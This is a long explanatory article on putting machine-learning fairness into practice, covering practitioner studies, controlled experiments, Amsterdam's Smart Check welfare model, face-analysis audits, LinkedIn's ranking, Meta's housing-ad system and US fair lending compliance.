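More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that practitioners, even those assigned to responsible AI work, often lack the necessary expertise or training. Many who wanted to use a fairness toolkit confused disparate impact, which compares groups' selection rates, with equal opportunity, which compares those rates only among people who deserve selection. They were also unsure how changing a model during training differs from adjusting its decisions afterwards.

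Some practitioners misused the tools. In a 2022 study by Deng and others, participants who considered sex a sensitive characteristic tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, although other inputs can reveal it. Kaur and others found in 2020 that data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model. Balayn and others reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every metric a toolkit offered without knowing what each one meant, and tried to justify the model with the metrics they picked.

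The invented benefits office's model satisfies predictive parity and equal opportunity, yet it wrongly flags honest applicants four times as often in group A as in group B. A team that calculated all three comparisons could easily report only the first two and call the model fair without stating anything false.

An interviewee in the study by Boufaied and colleagues described something close to this for language models. The interviewee's team gave a chatbot the same query for Christian and Muslim test cases, and considered it fair if the results were equal. It also rephrased its queries many times and picked the wordings that made the chatbot's responses less sensitive to personal characteristics. That makes sense if the company builds those wordings into its product, but if they become the test, the team has selected questions that the chatbot passes.

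An engineer who understands the metrics can still get a misleading result, because the steps taken before using a toolkit affect what it measures. *FairPrep* (2019) reports that earlier studies often found wildly varying results for fairness methods because researchers hadn't tuned their models' hyperparameters, settings engineers choose before training, such as how complex a model may become. Data-cleaning choices also affected how well the methods worked.

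Cleaning the data can even hide a gap. Suppose that 100 of the 600 people in group B who can repay have no payslips on file, while the records for group A are complete. The lender's model approves 60 of those 100 people and 450 of the other 500, or 510 in total. An engineer who deletes incomplete records before running the toolkit will find an approval rate of 90 percent in group B, the same as in group A. With no gap reported, the lender will go on refusing people who can repay.

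Many critics of the tools want them to cover more than a model's output. More than 100 of the 161 studies in the review describe existing tools and guidelines as too general for real projects, and many point out that toolkits concentrate on predictions and offer little help with labelling data or choosing inputs. Only 19 of the studies proposed tools for a particular product, industry or stage of development. Researchers have begun to design more specific tools with the people who will use them. For example, ten practitioners helped design Farsight, a tool for identifying possible harms while people are still trying out ideas for an application built on a language model.

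### Weak support from employers

Better training wouldn't help an engineer who has no time to use it. More than 120 of the studies also report that companies give responsible AI work too little priority compared with other AI development. Teams are short of staff, and the model developers or product feature teams often set the timetable and budget. Interviewees described superficial checks for bias where they wanted to investigate properly. Senior managers often resisted proposals that would cost money or delay a launch.

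Practitioners feared that documentation was becoming a formality and that fairness assessments were becoming a performance for outsiders. Some colleagues avoided fairness work because other projects had more resources, and those who stayed often took on extra duties and burned out.

Counting papers doesn't establish how many companies have these problems. Researchers who ask about obstacles will hear about them, and people who do this work for a living have a reason to want larger budgets. But many researchers have kept reporting the same complaint since 2019, while companies were creating new roles and committees. A company can therefore have all five routines and still not give its engineers time to act on what they find.

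To win support for fairness work, some practitioners argue that it protects the company's reputation and long-term profits. Others point to regulation or customers. In some companies, work on explaining models gained support once customers visibly demanded it. Several researchers warn that relying on profit can reduce fairness work to branding, since a company that adopts a toolkit to look good has little reason to act on an embarrassing result.

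### Experiments on noticing and deciding

Interviews can't establish whether checklists make models fairer. If teams with checklists build fairer models, the checklist may have helped, or careful teams may be more willing to use one. An experimenter can separate these explanations by giving a routine to some engineers and not to others. In 2020 the economist Bo Cowgill complained of a "lack of empirical data about AI process and outcomes", as Klein (2020) reports in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*. The later review includes only two controlled experiments, which suggests that the shortage continued.

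In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a task. The eleven who also had a datasheet referred to it, and they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the engineers without one.

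This supports the claim that documentation can direct attention at a useful moment. The evidence is limited, because the groups were small and people who have to narrate their thoughts may notice more than they would during ordinary work. The engineers also received a finished datasheet, whereas in a company somebody has to write it, probably under the time pressure that so many interviewees describe.

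Noticing a problem doesn't always lead to a different decision. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the Association for Computing Machinery's code, which Mittelstadt had criticised as short and theoretical. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios, and told some of them to consider the code. This instruction had no observable effect on their answers.

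The experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the routine, in which a company sends its engineers a document and expects their decisions to change. It doesn't show that codes are useless, because the participants were answering questions about hypothetical cases, and a single instruction is quite unlike working for years in an organisation that enforces its code.

Training about bias can have the same limitation. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) describes a large experiment in a company, where a training programme combined lectures with an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal associations that people don't report. Participants became more aware of the need to support women, and their attitudes improved, but the effect on their decisions was not significant. The paper's explanation is that people who want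 to correct a bias must also know its size, its direction and how to adjust for it, and the programme gave little guidance on adjusting. The programme concerned people's own judgements, not models they built, but the explanation may also apply to engineers.

### Four hundred engineers and one task

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) went further in *Biased Programmers?* and measured the models that engineers built. About 400 engineers each built a model to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Most were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. Almost a third of the bootcamp participants had already worked as software engineers for a household-name company. Another 60 subjects were freelancers hired online, far fewer than the 200 that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua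 (2019) had planned when they registered the trial.

The researchers assigned each engineer at random to one of four conditions:

| Condition | Training data | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Skewed against women | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Skewed against women | A non-technical reminder that bias was possible |
| Reminder and guidance | Skewed against women | The reminder, plus a short paper in plain language on correcting for a skewed sample |

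The data came from an international survey that tests adults' skills. The sample was skewed in who it included, which is a common problem in practice. For instance, an employer that wants to predict job performance usually has records only for the people it hired, who may not resemble everyone who applies.

Every engineer then predicted scores for the same 20,000 people, producing 8.2 million predictions. The researchers knew the true scores, so they could measure each model's errors. They also submitted applications that were identical except for the person's gender and compared the predictions.

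Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of its benefit came from engineers' behaviour, because those with representative data worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives. The researchers varied these incentives at random by changing the accuracy that bootcamp participants needed to pass and the extra credit they could earn. Engineers with good data have more reason to work longer because each extra hour improves the model more.

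The reminder made the models more accurate, but mostly by reducing variance rather than bias. Variance is scatter, while bias here means error that leans in one direction. Suppose five engineers' models predict the score of a woman whose true score is 250:

| | Five predictions | Average | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 200, 220, 230, 240, 260 | 230 | 800 |
| With the reminder | 220, 225, 230, 235, 240 | 230 | 450 |

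In this invented example, the error falls by almost half because the predictions are closer together, but on average they are still 20 points too low. A company that checked only overall accuracy would conclude that its reminder had worked, even though its models still underrated women as much as before.

Technical guidance had mixed results. Engineers who understood it reduced bias, but most didn't follow the advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The first group's success is harder to interpret than the comparison between conditions, because the researchers could randomise who received the guidance but not who understood it. Engineers who understood it may already have been more skilled. The interviews suggest that many engineers can't apply a correct method from a short document, which is the practical difficulty for a company.

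The researchers also found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code than other engineers. But two men's models were more likely to make similar errors, so averaging a man's model with a woman's cancelled more error than averaging two men's. On this evidence, a company shouldn't expect a woman working alone on a model to remove bias, but it may gain by combining the work of different people.

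Cowgill and colleagues caution that many of their results may be specific to their setting. Their four-page summary ranks the interventions but doesn't give the size of each effect, so a manager can't use it to decide whether better data would be worth the cost when a reminder is almost free. The task was also unusually favourable to fairness because engineers earned grades or bonuses for accuracy on a representative population, so correcting the skew improved their results. An employer that tested its models on the same skewed records used to train them would not reward the correction and might penalise it.

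The engineers with better data also did not have to obtain it themselves. The lender's engineers might learn from a datasheet what the repayment records leave out and understand why that matters, but they could not fill the gap unless someone with a budget agreed to pay for the missing data.

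## Whether the changes reach the people affected

Cowgill and colleagues could measure each model's bias because they already knew everyone's score and no decisions depended on the predictions. When an organisation uses a model for real decisions, making the model fairer may not improve how people are treated. Staff may ignore its recommendations, or the people it spares from one harm may lose out in some other way. Most published studies measure only the model's errors, because those are the easiest to count.

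A fall in those errors is by itself weak evidence that a change to the model helped. If a lender changes its model and the gap in approval rates narrows the following year, the new model may be the cause, or different people may have applied. To find out, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened under the old model, ideally by running both versions at the same time on similar people. Few organisations do this and publish the results. Amsterdam came closer than most with Smart Check, and its records are detailed enough to show where the effort went wrong.

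### What Amsterdam wanted from the model

Until 2007, Amsterdam's welfare department visited the home of everyone who applied for benefits. By 2019, when the city began designing a model called Smart Check, caseworkers were choosing whom to investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites figures from a city adviser showing that more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to be less biased than its caseworkers, and to help it investigate fewer people and find problems in a higher share of cases. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

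Officials knew the harm a bad system could do. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. The label "investigation worthy" reflected city staff's judgement, not a finding of fraud, so a case could receive it because of an honest mistake on a form. The 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which builds its score largely by adding up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see which inputs raised the score.

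The city consulted its data protection officer, the consultancy Deloitte and the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The first two approved the project, but the council did not. The council's comments led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. On Open Research Amsterdam, the municipality credits the council with "valuable input", which is a fair description of its part in those changes. In March 2022, however, the council told the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council wrote that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so an algorithm was disproportionate, but the city went ahead.

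### Four measures of the first model

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
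| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation (the false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

Dutch and non-Dutch applicants could both make accurate complaints about the same model. A Dutch applicant could point to the second row, which shows that a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be mistaken, and a non-Dutch applicant could point to any of the other rows.

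The base rates follow from these figures. If 13.70 percent of all Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged, and these made up 25.86 percent of the Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, then about 53 percent did not warrant it and 47 percent did. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives 40 and 60 percent. Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, the model would rightly flag 209 of the 470 Dutch applicants who warranted investigation and 354 of the 597 non-Dutch ones. Compared with Dutch applicants, it flagged a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants who warranted investigation and a much larger share of those who did not.

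These base rates are many times the 7 percent of beneficiaries whom caseworkers ordinarily flagged, so the table probably describes a selected set of cases rather than a typical year's applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks staff may have been quicker to judge a non-Dutch application suspect. If so, part of the difference between 47 and 60 percent reflects how staff labeled the applications rather than differences in the applications themselves.

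The city chose to equalise the third measure because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. This measure is also more practical because the city could calculate it by rechecking only flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were sound.

But the city's choice of denominator made the disparity look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants were 29 percent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged when the city divided the number of wrongful flags by everyone in the group, and 70 percent more likely when it divided by only those who did not warrant investigation. Equalizing the first rate would have left much of the second gap in place. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15 percent of each group, with the same base rates, applicants who did not warrant investigation would have had a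 28 percent chance of being flagged if they were Dutch and a 37 percent chance if they were not.

### Reweighting the training data

Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, whereas the model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers were.

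The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct this. They reweighted the training data by nationality, which weakened the link between non-Western nationality and being "investigation worthy". In the next round of tests, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. Internal tests also suggested the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

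De Zwart, the critic who had been advising the city informally, warned that equal totals could hide unequal treatment within a group. For example, the model might wrongly flag 20 of 200 Dutch applicants, 10 men and 10 women, and 20 of 200 non-Dutch applicants, 5 men and 15 women. The rate is the same for both nationality groups, but non-Dutch women are wrongly flagged three times as often as non-Dutch men. A city could also test for differences by nationality and gender combined, then look at migrant women in a particular district, and continue with smaller groups until they were too small to measure.

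### Whether closing one gap must widen another

After the reweighting, the gap in false positives narrowed, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports presents it as a mathematical certainty that, where base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition increases it by another.

This claim goes further than the impossibility theorems, which allow one gap to shrink without another growing. Amsterdam's numbers provide a counterexample to it. A model that made no mistakes would flag 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones, a gap of 13 points compared with 18 in the first model. The other three gaps in the table would disappear. A real model would make some mistakes, but one partway between the first model and a perfect one could also narrow all four gaps.

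The second gap grew in Amsterdam because of how the model's errors were distributed between the two groups. Before reweighting, non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. Reweighting tends to remove the least certain flags from one group and add uncertain flags to the other. The remaining non-Dutch flags would then be right more often and the Dutch flags wrong more often, which widens a gap that already favoured non-Dutch applicants. Better information about applicants might have helped both groups.

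Reweighting can improve two definitions of fairness at once. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 simulated datasets to compare models trained with and without it. Reweighting reduced the differences between groups in how many people the model selected and in how many true cases it missed. They tracked only these two measures, so a third may have worsened.

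Their more troubling result is that, when the group with more true cases was also a minority, the model missed about 82 more cases per 10,000 of that group's members than before. Roughly three-quarters of the progress towards equal miss rates came from this deterioration, not from finding more cases in the other group. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a team that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the deterioration.

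In medicine, a missed case is a patient who goes without care, but in Amsterdam, an applicant who was missed was left alone. The same shift would therefore favour non-Dutch applicants, the group with the higher base rate, and more Dutch applicants would be flagged. The city's test results look like a success either way, because the gap closes whether non-Dutch applicants are flagged less or Dutch applicants are flagged more.

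### The 2023 pilot

In the pilot, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 live applications, and its flags now had consequences. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register dates the pilot to April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August.

The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. Its bias had also reversed and was now against women and Dutch nationals. De Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project instead and announced the decision to the city council in late November 2023. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the decision to autumn 2024, which conflicts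 with the date of the council meeting.) The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Several explanations for the failure compete, and each accounts for only part of it.

- The threshold was too low for a population with far fewer "investigation worthy" cases than the training data. This explains why the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed that, but it doesn't explain why the bias reversed.
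- The reweighting overcorrected. The city chose its weights to cancel a pattern in old investigations. If nationality and the label were less closely linked among the people who applied in 2023, the same weights would have pushed too far and produced a bias against Dutch applicants. But the city did not reweight by gender, and that bias reversed too.
- The reversal was partly chance. Suppose that half the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women, about the 22 percent difference that the city found. Even if the model were equally likely to make a mistake about either sex, a gap at least that large would turn up about 8 percent of the time.
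- The people checking the flags were biased. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 40 in each group have done nothing wrong. If the reviewers mistakenly confirm 10 of the 40 flags against innocent non-Dutch applicants, the records will show 40 wrong flags in one group and 30 in the other. The model will seem biased against Dutch people when the reviewers are biased against everyone else. This would also fit the pattern that the city found in its caseworkers' decisions.

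The published data can't settle the matter. City staff were unusually open in running the reporters' code on the real records and returning totals for eight characteristics in three datasets, before and after reweighting. But the totals for women and for non-Dutch applicants are separate, so outsiders can't examine the results for non-Dutch women. They also can't check whether the people who applied in 2023 resembled those in the earlier test.

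The pilot also lacked a clear control group. According to the Pulitzer Center, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced caseworkers completely, so the city could no longer compare them. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers is based on the caseworkers' results with earlier applicants. A fairer test would have randomly assigned each new application to the model or a caseworker, then had reviewers judge it without knowing which had screened it. The reviewers would also have needed to check some unflagged applications.

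### What changed for welfare applicants

The cancellation protected people from a model that did not work, but it returned them to a process that has its own biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called stopping the pilot "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

About four years of work therefore produced only slight documented gains for applicants. The figures count flags, which don't directly measure what applicants experience. An applicant would care whether the money came late or an investigator visited. The first model's improvement in testing changed neither, because the tests had no consequences for applicants. In the pilot, which did have consequences for them, the city flagged more people.

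Members of the Participation Council had wanted help with other problems: benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant paperwork, and the city's distrust. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Such a model could also make more errors for some groups than for others, but a person flagged by mistake would only receive an unnecessary letter.

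Other benefit recipients seem to share the council's doubts. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slower human decision and a faster AI decision with a higher risk of wrongful refusal. People on benefits were considerably more reluctant to choose AI than others. Those not on benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Officials who have never claimed benefits might similarly misjudge what applicants would consider an improvement.

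### Face analysis after an audit

Other organisations have reported clearer success. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products made few errors on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies and published the results. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, reports an August 2018 test of the same three companies' products, along with Amazon's and Kairos's, on the same photographs.

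| Company | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Error, lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

All three companies had released new versions in between. The new versions narrowed the gap by making fewer mistakes about darker-skinned women, without making more about lighter-skinned men. Amsterdam's data scientists had no such easy remedy, because whether an application deserves investigation is far more open to dispute than the gender of a known politician in a photograph.

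Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, can't serve as a control group because they were tested only once, in 2018. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women might have been 31 percent for years, or it might have fallen from 50 percent in the same months that Microsoft's fell. The two companies' high error rates suggest only that the technology had not become accurate everywhere. The first audit probably prompted the improvements at the companies it named, given the timing and their public responses, but the study can't separate the audit's effect from that of work already under way. Those companies also knew which kind of photograph they would be judged on, and good results on formal portraits of politicians may not carry over to photographs taken on a dark street.

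It is harder to say who benefited. A woman whom a product no longer mistakes for a man avoids an insult, and perhaps being turned away by a business that relies on the guess. Someone who objects to a shop or a police force analysing her face at all gains nothing from greater accuracy. The companies later went some way towards meeting that objection. In 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and analysis, and Amazon suspended police use of its product. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed gender, and its removal protected anyone it had harmed better than a lower error rate did.

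### LinkedIn's search results

Of these cases, LinkedIn's had the best control. Recruiters use its search tool to find candidates, and few look far down the list. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), by Sahin Cem Geyik, Stuart Ambler and Krishnaram Kenthapadi, describes a step the company added to reorder the results. If 40 percent of the members who match a search are women, the step keeps women at about 40 percent of the candidates near the top, and otherwise follows the original ranking as closely as it can.

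LinkedIn showed the reordered results to some recruiters, chosen at random, and the old results to others. Both groups were searching at the same time, so changes in the job market or in who used the site could not explain a difference between them. The share of searches with representative results nearly tripled, to more than 95 percent. The number of messages recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn extended the new ranking to all recruiters worldwide.

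The experiment shows convincingly that the new step changed what recruiters saw. The total number of messages held steady, which is reassuring for LinkedIn's business, but women could have received a larger, smaller or unchanged share of them. Getting a job also takes an interview and an offer, which happen outside LinkedIn.

Tom Sühr, Sophie Hilgard and Himabindu Lakkaraju tested whether fairer rankings change whom employers choose in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2021). They asked people to act as employers and choose workers from ranked lists based on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. Fairer rankings generally led participants to choose more candidates from the underrepresented group, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles. When participants already preferred men for a task, moving women up the list helped less. The participants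 weren't hiring anyone, so the study suggests how LinkedIn's change might fail to reach candidates but doesn't measure how often that happens.

LinkedIn's researchers have since proposed a clearer separation between equal treatment and wider questions of equity. Under their 2023 proposal, the company's models should treat people equally, so that a score means the same thing for every group, and the company should address equity in the design of its products. The reordering step is part of product design, because it changes the list for reasons other than errors in the original scores.

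### Meta's housing advertisements

In Meta's case, a measure was set by agreement and officially checked, and an independent experiment measured something else. When a Facebook user is about to see an advertisement, Meta runs an automatic auction that multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that this user will respond, then adds a score for the advertisement's quality. If the system estimates that white users are more likely to respond to an advertisement for a rental flat, it will show them the advertisement more often, even if the landlord asked for a mixed audience.

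In June 2022 the US government accused Meta of discriminating in this way. Meta settled and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing advertisements, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. While an advertisement runs, the system compares the makeup of the people seeing it with that of the people eligible to see it, and adjusts the bids to bring the two closer. "Variance" is the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the makeup to match. If women make up half the eligible audience, weighted by how many advertisements each person normally sees, but receive 60 percent of the views, the variance is 10 percent.

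The consultancy Guidehouse checks whether Meta meets the agreed targets. In one reporting period, 81.3 percent of housing advertisements had a variance of 10 percent or less by estimated race, just above the target of 80.1 percent. Guidehouse works from totals that Meta supplies. These include no advertisements delivered without the system, so no one can tell from them how much difference the system made.

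Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, created the missing comparison by buying advertisements in pairs. The two advertisements in each pair were identical, with a budget of $20 for a day, except that they labelled one as a housing advertisement, which switches the system on. None of the advertisements was actually for housing, because Meta may reject a housing advertisement without the label, so they advertised other things, such as golf and a hair product. They ran 36 pairs, half to study race and half to study gender, and aimed each at a balanced list of North Carolina voters.

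The system reduced the racial variance from above 10 percent in all 18 pairs to below 10 percent in all 18, and to below 5 percent in 15 of them. Gender variance had less room to improve, because it was already below 5 percent in 15 of its 18 pairs. The researchers did not know Meta's target for each audience, so they estimated it by averaging the results with the system on. This weakens the findings, because those results were bound to lie fairly close to their own average. Still, with the system on, advertisements for golf and for a hair product reached audiences with a similar racial mix, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance.

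On average, the advertisements also reached 9.82 percent fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 percent. Six of the pairs were for the hair product, which Meta would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women. In four of these, both groups being compared saw the advertisement less often than they would have without the system, which is an example of levelling down in a deployed product.

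The agreed measure can miss such a loss because it counts views, not people. If 100 men each see an advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times, its gender variance is zero. The measure also counts every advertisement equally, whatever its size. Using data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could meet the target for racial variance while leaving out the largest 19 percent of advertisements, in which case almost 79 percent of views would go uncorrected. They don't claim that Meta does this.

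Meta later voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, where it seems to have less effect. When the hair product advertisement was labelled as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its views went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the share was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent without any label. The test used only this advertisement, so the difference may be smaller or larger for others. Court oversight of the housing system was to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

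For someone looking for a flat, an even mix of viewers matters less than whether the advertisement appears at all. Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method that did better on both counts. They split the $20 into four campaigns of $5, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of comparisons, each group saw more of the advertisement than under Meta's system, for the same money. Most advertisers could not do this themselves because they don't know the race of the people they are trying to reach, but Meta already estimates it to run its current system.

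## Whether legal duty and inspection make the difference

Meta's system for housing advertisements resulted from a legal settlement. On one view, organisations reliably turn fairness into engineering only when someone outside the organisation can demand it. Mittelstadt's premise about accountability supports this view, as does the experience of engineers in technology firms whose voluntary routines lose out to deadlines. American lending is the best test of this view, because lenders there have had a legal duty not to discriminate for about 50 years and have used scoring models for most of that time.

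### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic, as when a bank charges women more because they are women, or does so using an obvious proxy for sex. Disparate impact requires no such intent and occurs when a bank applies one rule to everyone, the rule disadvantages one protected group more than others, and the bank cannot justify it. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in 1971, in a case about an employer that required a high school diploma for jobs people could do without one.

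A disparity alone isn't illegal. The bank can answer that its rule serves a legitimate business need, and its challenger can reply that another rule would serve that need about as well and do less harm. When the rule is a model, the alternative is called a less discriminatory algorithm.

Two statutes apply these ideas to lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers credit of every kind. Regulation B, which implements the 1974 Act, recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test" for almost half a century, until July 2026.

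### A credit model inside a bank

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is the first empirical account of how lenders comply with fair lending law. It draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations. Every interviewee from an institution subject to the law described a dedicated fair lending unit, which technology firms often lack. Procedures differed, but a model usually went through the same stages.

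Suppose the invented lender operates in the United States and has a new approval model. Its staff first rate the model's risk, mainly by how directly it affects customers. A model that approves loans or sets interest rates gets the deepest review, while one that forecasts help desk calls might get hardly any.

Reviewers then check the input variables, mainly to prevent disparate treatment. They look for protected characteristics and obvious stand-ins for them, and ask whether each input has an intuitive connection with repaying a loan. They also calculate how closely the inputs correlate with protected characteristics. A former regulator described green, yellow and red lists. Green variables have a clear and defensible link to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and modellers may not use red ones. The lender would probably put income on the green list and debate where postcodes belong.

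A high-risk model also gets a disparate impact test. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by the highest approval rate of any group. If the lender approves 750 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 570 of 1,000 in group B, the ratio is 0.57/0.75, or 0.76. Staff then check whether the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

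Lenders need to know each applicant's race to do this, but outside mortgage lending they seldom know it. Most estimate it from surname and address, a method that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises many lenders, had indicated they could use. The estimates contain errors, and Black and colleagues add that having an accepted method gives lenders a reason not to ask borrowers their race.

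One lawyer's institution compared the default rates its model predicted for each group with the group's past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if the predictions were no worse. This test is close to calibration, while the adverse impact ratio measures demographic parity, so two banks could both report that they had tested for disparate impact but use incompatible measures. Past default rates are also a doubtful standard, because they leave out refused applicants and may be higher in a group that used to get loans on worse terms.

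### Removing one variable or comparing thousands of models

If the test finds a disparity, the lender looks for a less discriminatory algorithm. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, in which staff remove one input, retrain the model, check the result, put the input back and remove the next. A few described building thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings, then choosing the one with the smallest disparity among those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the original.

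Invented results for the lender show how much the method matters:

| Model | Accuracy | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 750 | 570 | 0.76 |
| Without postcode | 86.7% | 740 | 570 | 0.77 |
| Without income | 81.0% | 700 | 600 | 0.86 |
| Best of 5,000 candidates | 86.2% | 740 | 610 | 0.82 |

Dropping the postcode has almost no effect, and dropping income helps group B but makes the model much less accurate. A lender that stopped there could honestly report that it had looked for an alternative and found none. The wider search finds a model that approves 40 more people in group B and 10 fewer in group A, while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy.

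With 40 inputs, drop-one analysis tries 40 alternatives, but there are more than a trillion ways to choose which inputs to keep, even without changing any other setting. Several interviewees said the method no longer works for complex models. One engineer called it "old school", and another had found a newer technique far more effective. In the wider search, the best of 5,000 candidates will do well partly by luck, so the lender should test it on records that weren't used in the search.

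### Examinations and lawsuits

One lawyer interviewed said that without the legal risk, their firm "wouldn't even do this review". A vendor who also knew the insurance industry had seen no regular testing there and did not expect any until the law required it. Another lawyer pointed out that testing without a legal mandate can create legal risk, presumably because a record of a disparity helps anyone who sues.

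They gave more credit to routine inspection than to lawsuits. In a fair lending examination, officials visit the lender and look for evidence of discrimination, whether or not they suspect any. They can tell the lender to correct a weakness and can start formal enforcement if it doesn't. The lawyer just quoted said that the search for alternatives was more about avoiding "an unpleasant fair lending exam" than about litigation.

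A plausible reason is that someone refused a loan sees only that one decision, not the model or the other applicants' results, and so rarely has grounds to sue. An examiner can ask for the test results and comes back later. By contrast, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law acts almost entirely on complaints, so a rejected applicant usually has to suspect the software before any official looks at it.

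Lawsuits and enforcement still matter. Firms take an examiner's advice seriously because a penalty may follow, and one fair lending team cited each new settlement against another firm to argue for higher standards at its own. Examiners' expectations can also limit what teams test for. The law prohibits discrimination by age, religion and marital status, among other grounds, but one engineer's contacts mostly tested for race and sex discrimination because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

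### What can stop the fairer model

Finding a better model doesn't oblige a lender to use it. The fair lending unit advises, but an executive may decide that the alternative costs too much and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. The business side usually also decides, mostly case by case, how much performance it will give up. Some firms measured performance by accuracy and others by forecast losses in dollars. According to a former regulator, several companies allowed no loss of performance. That limit would exclude every alternative in the table.

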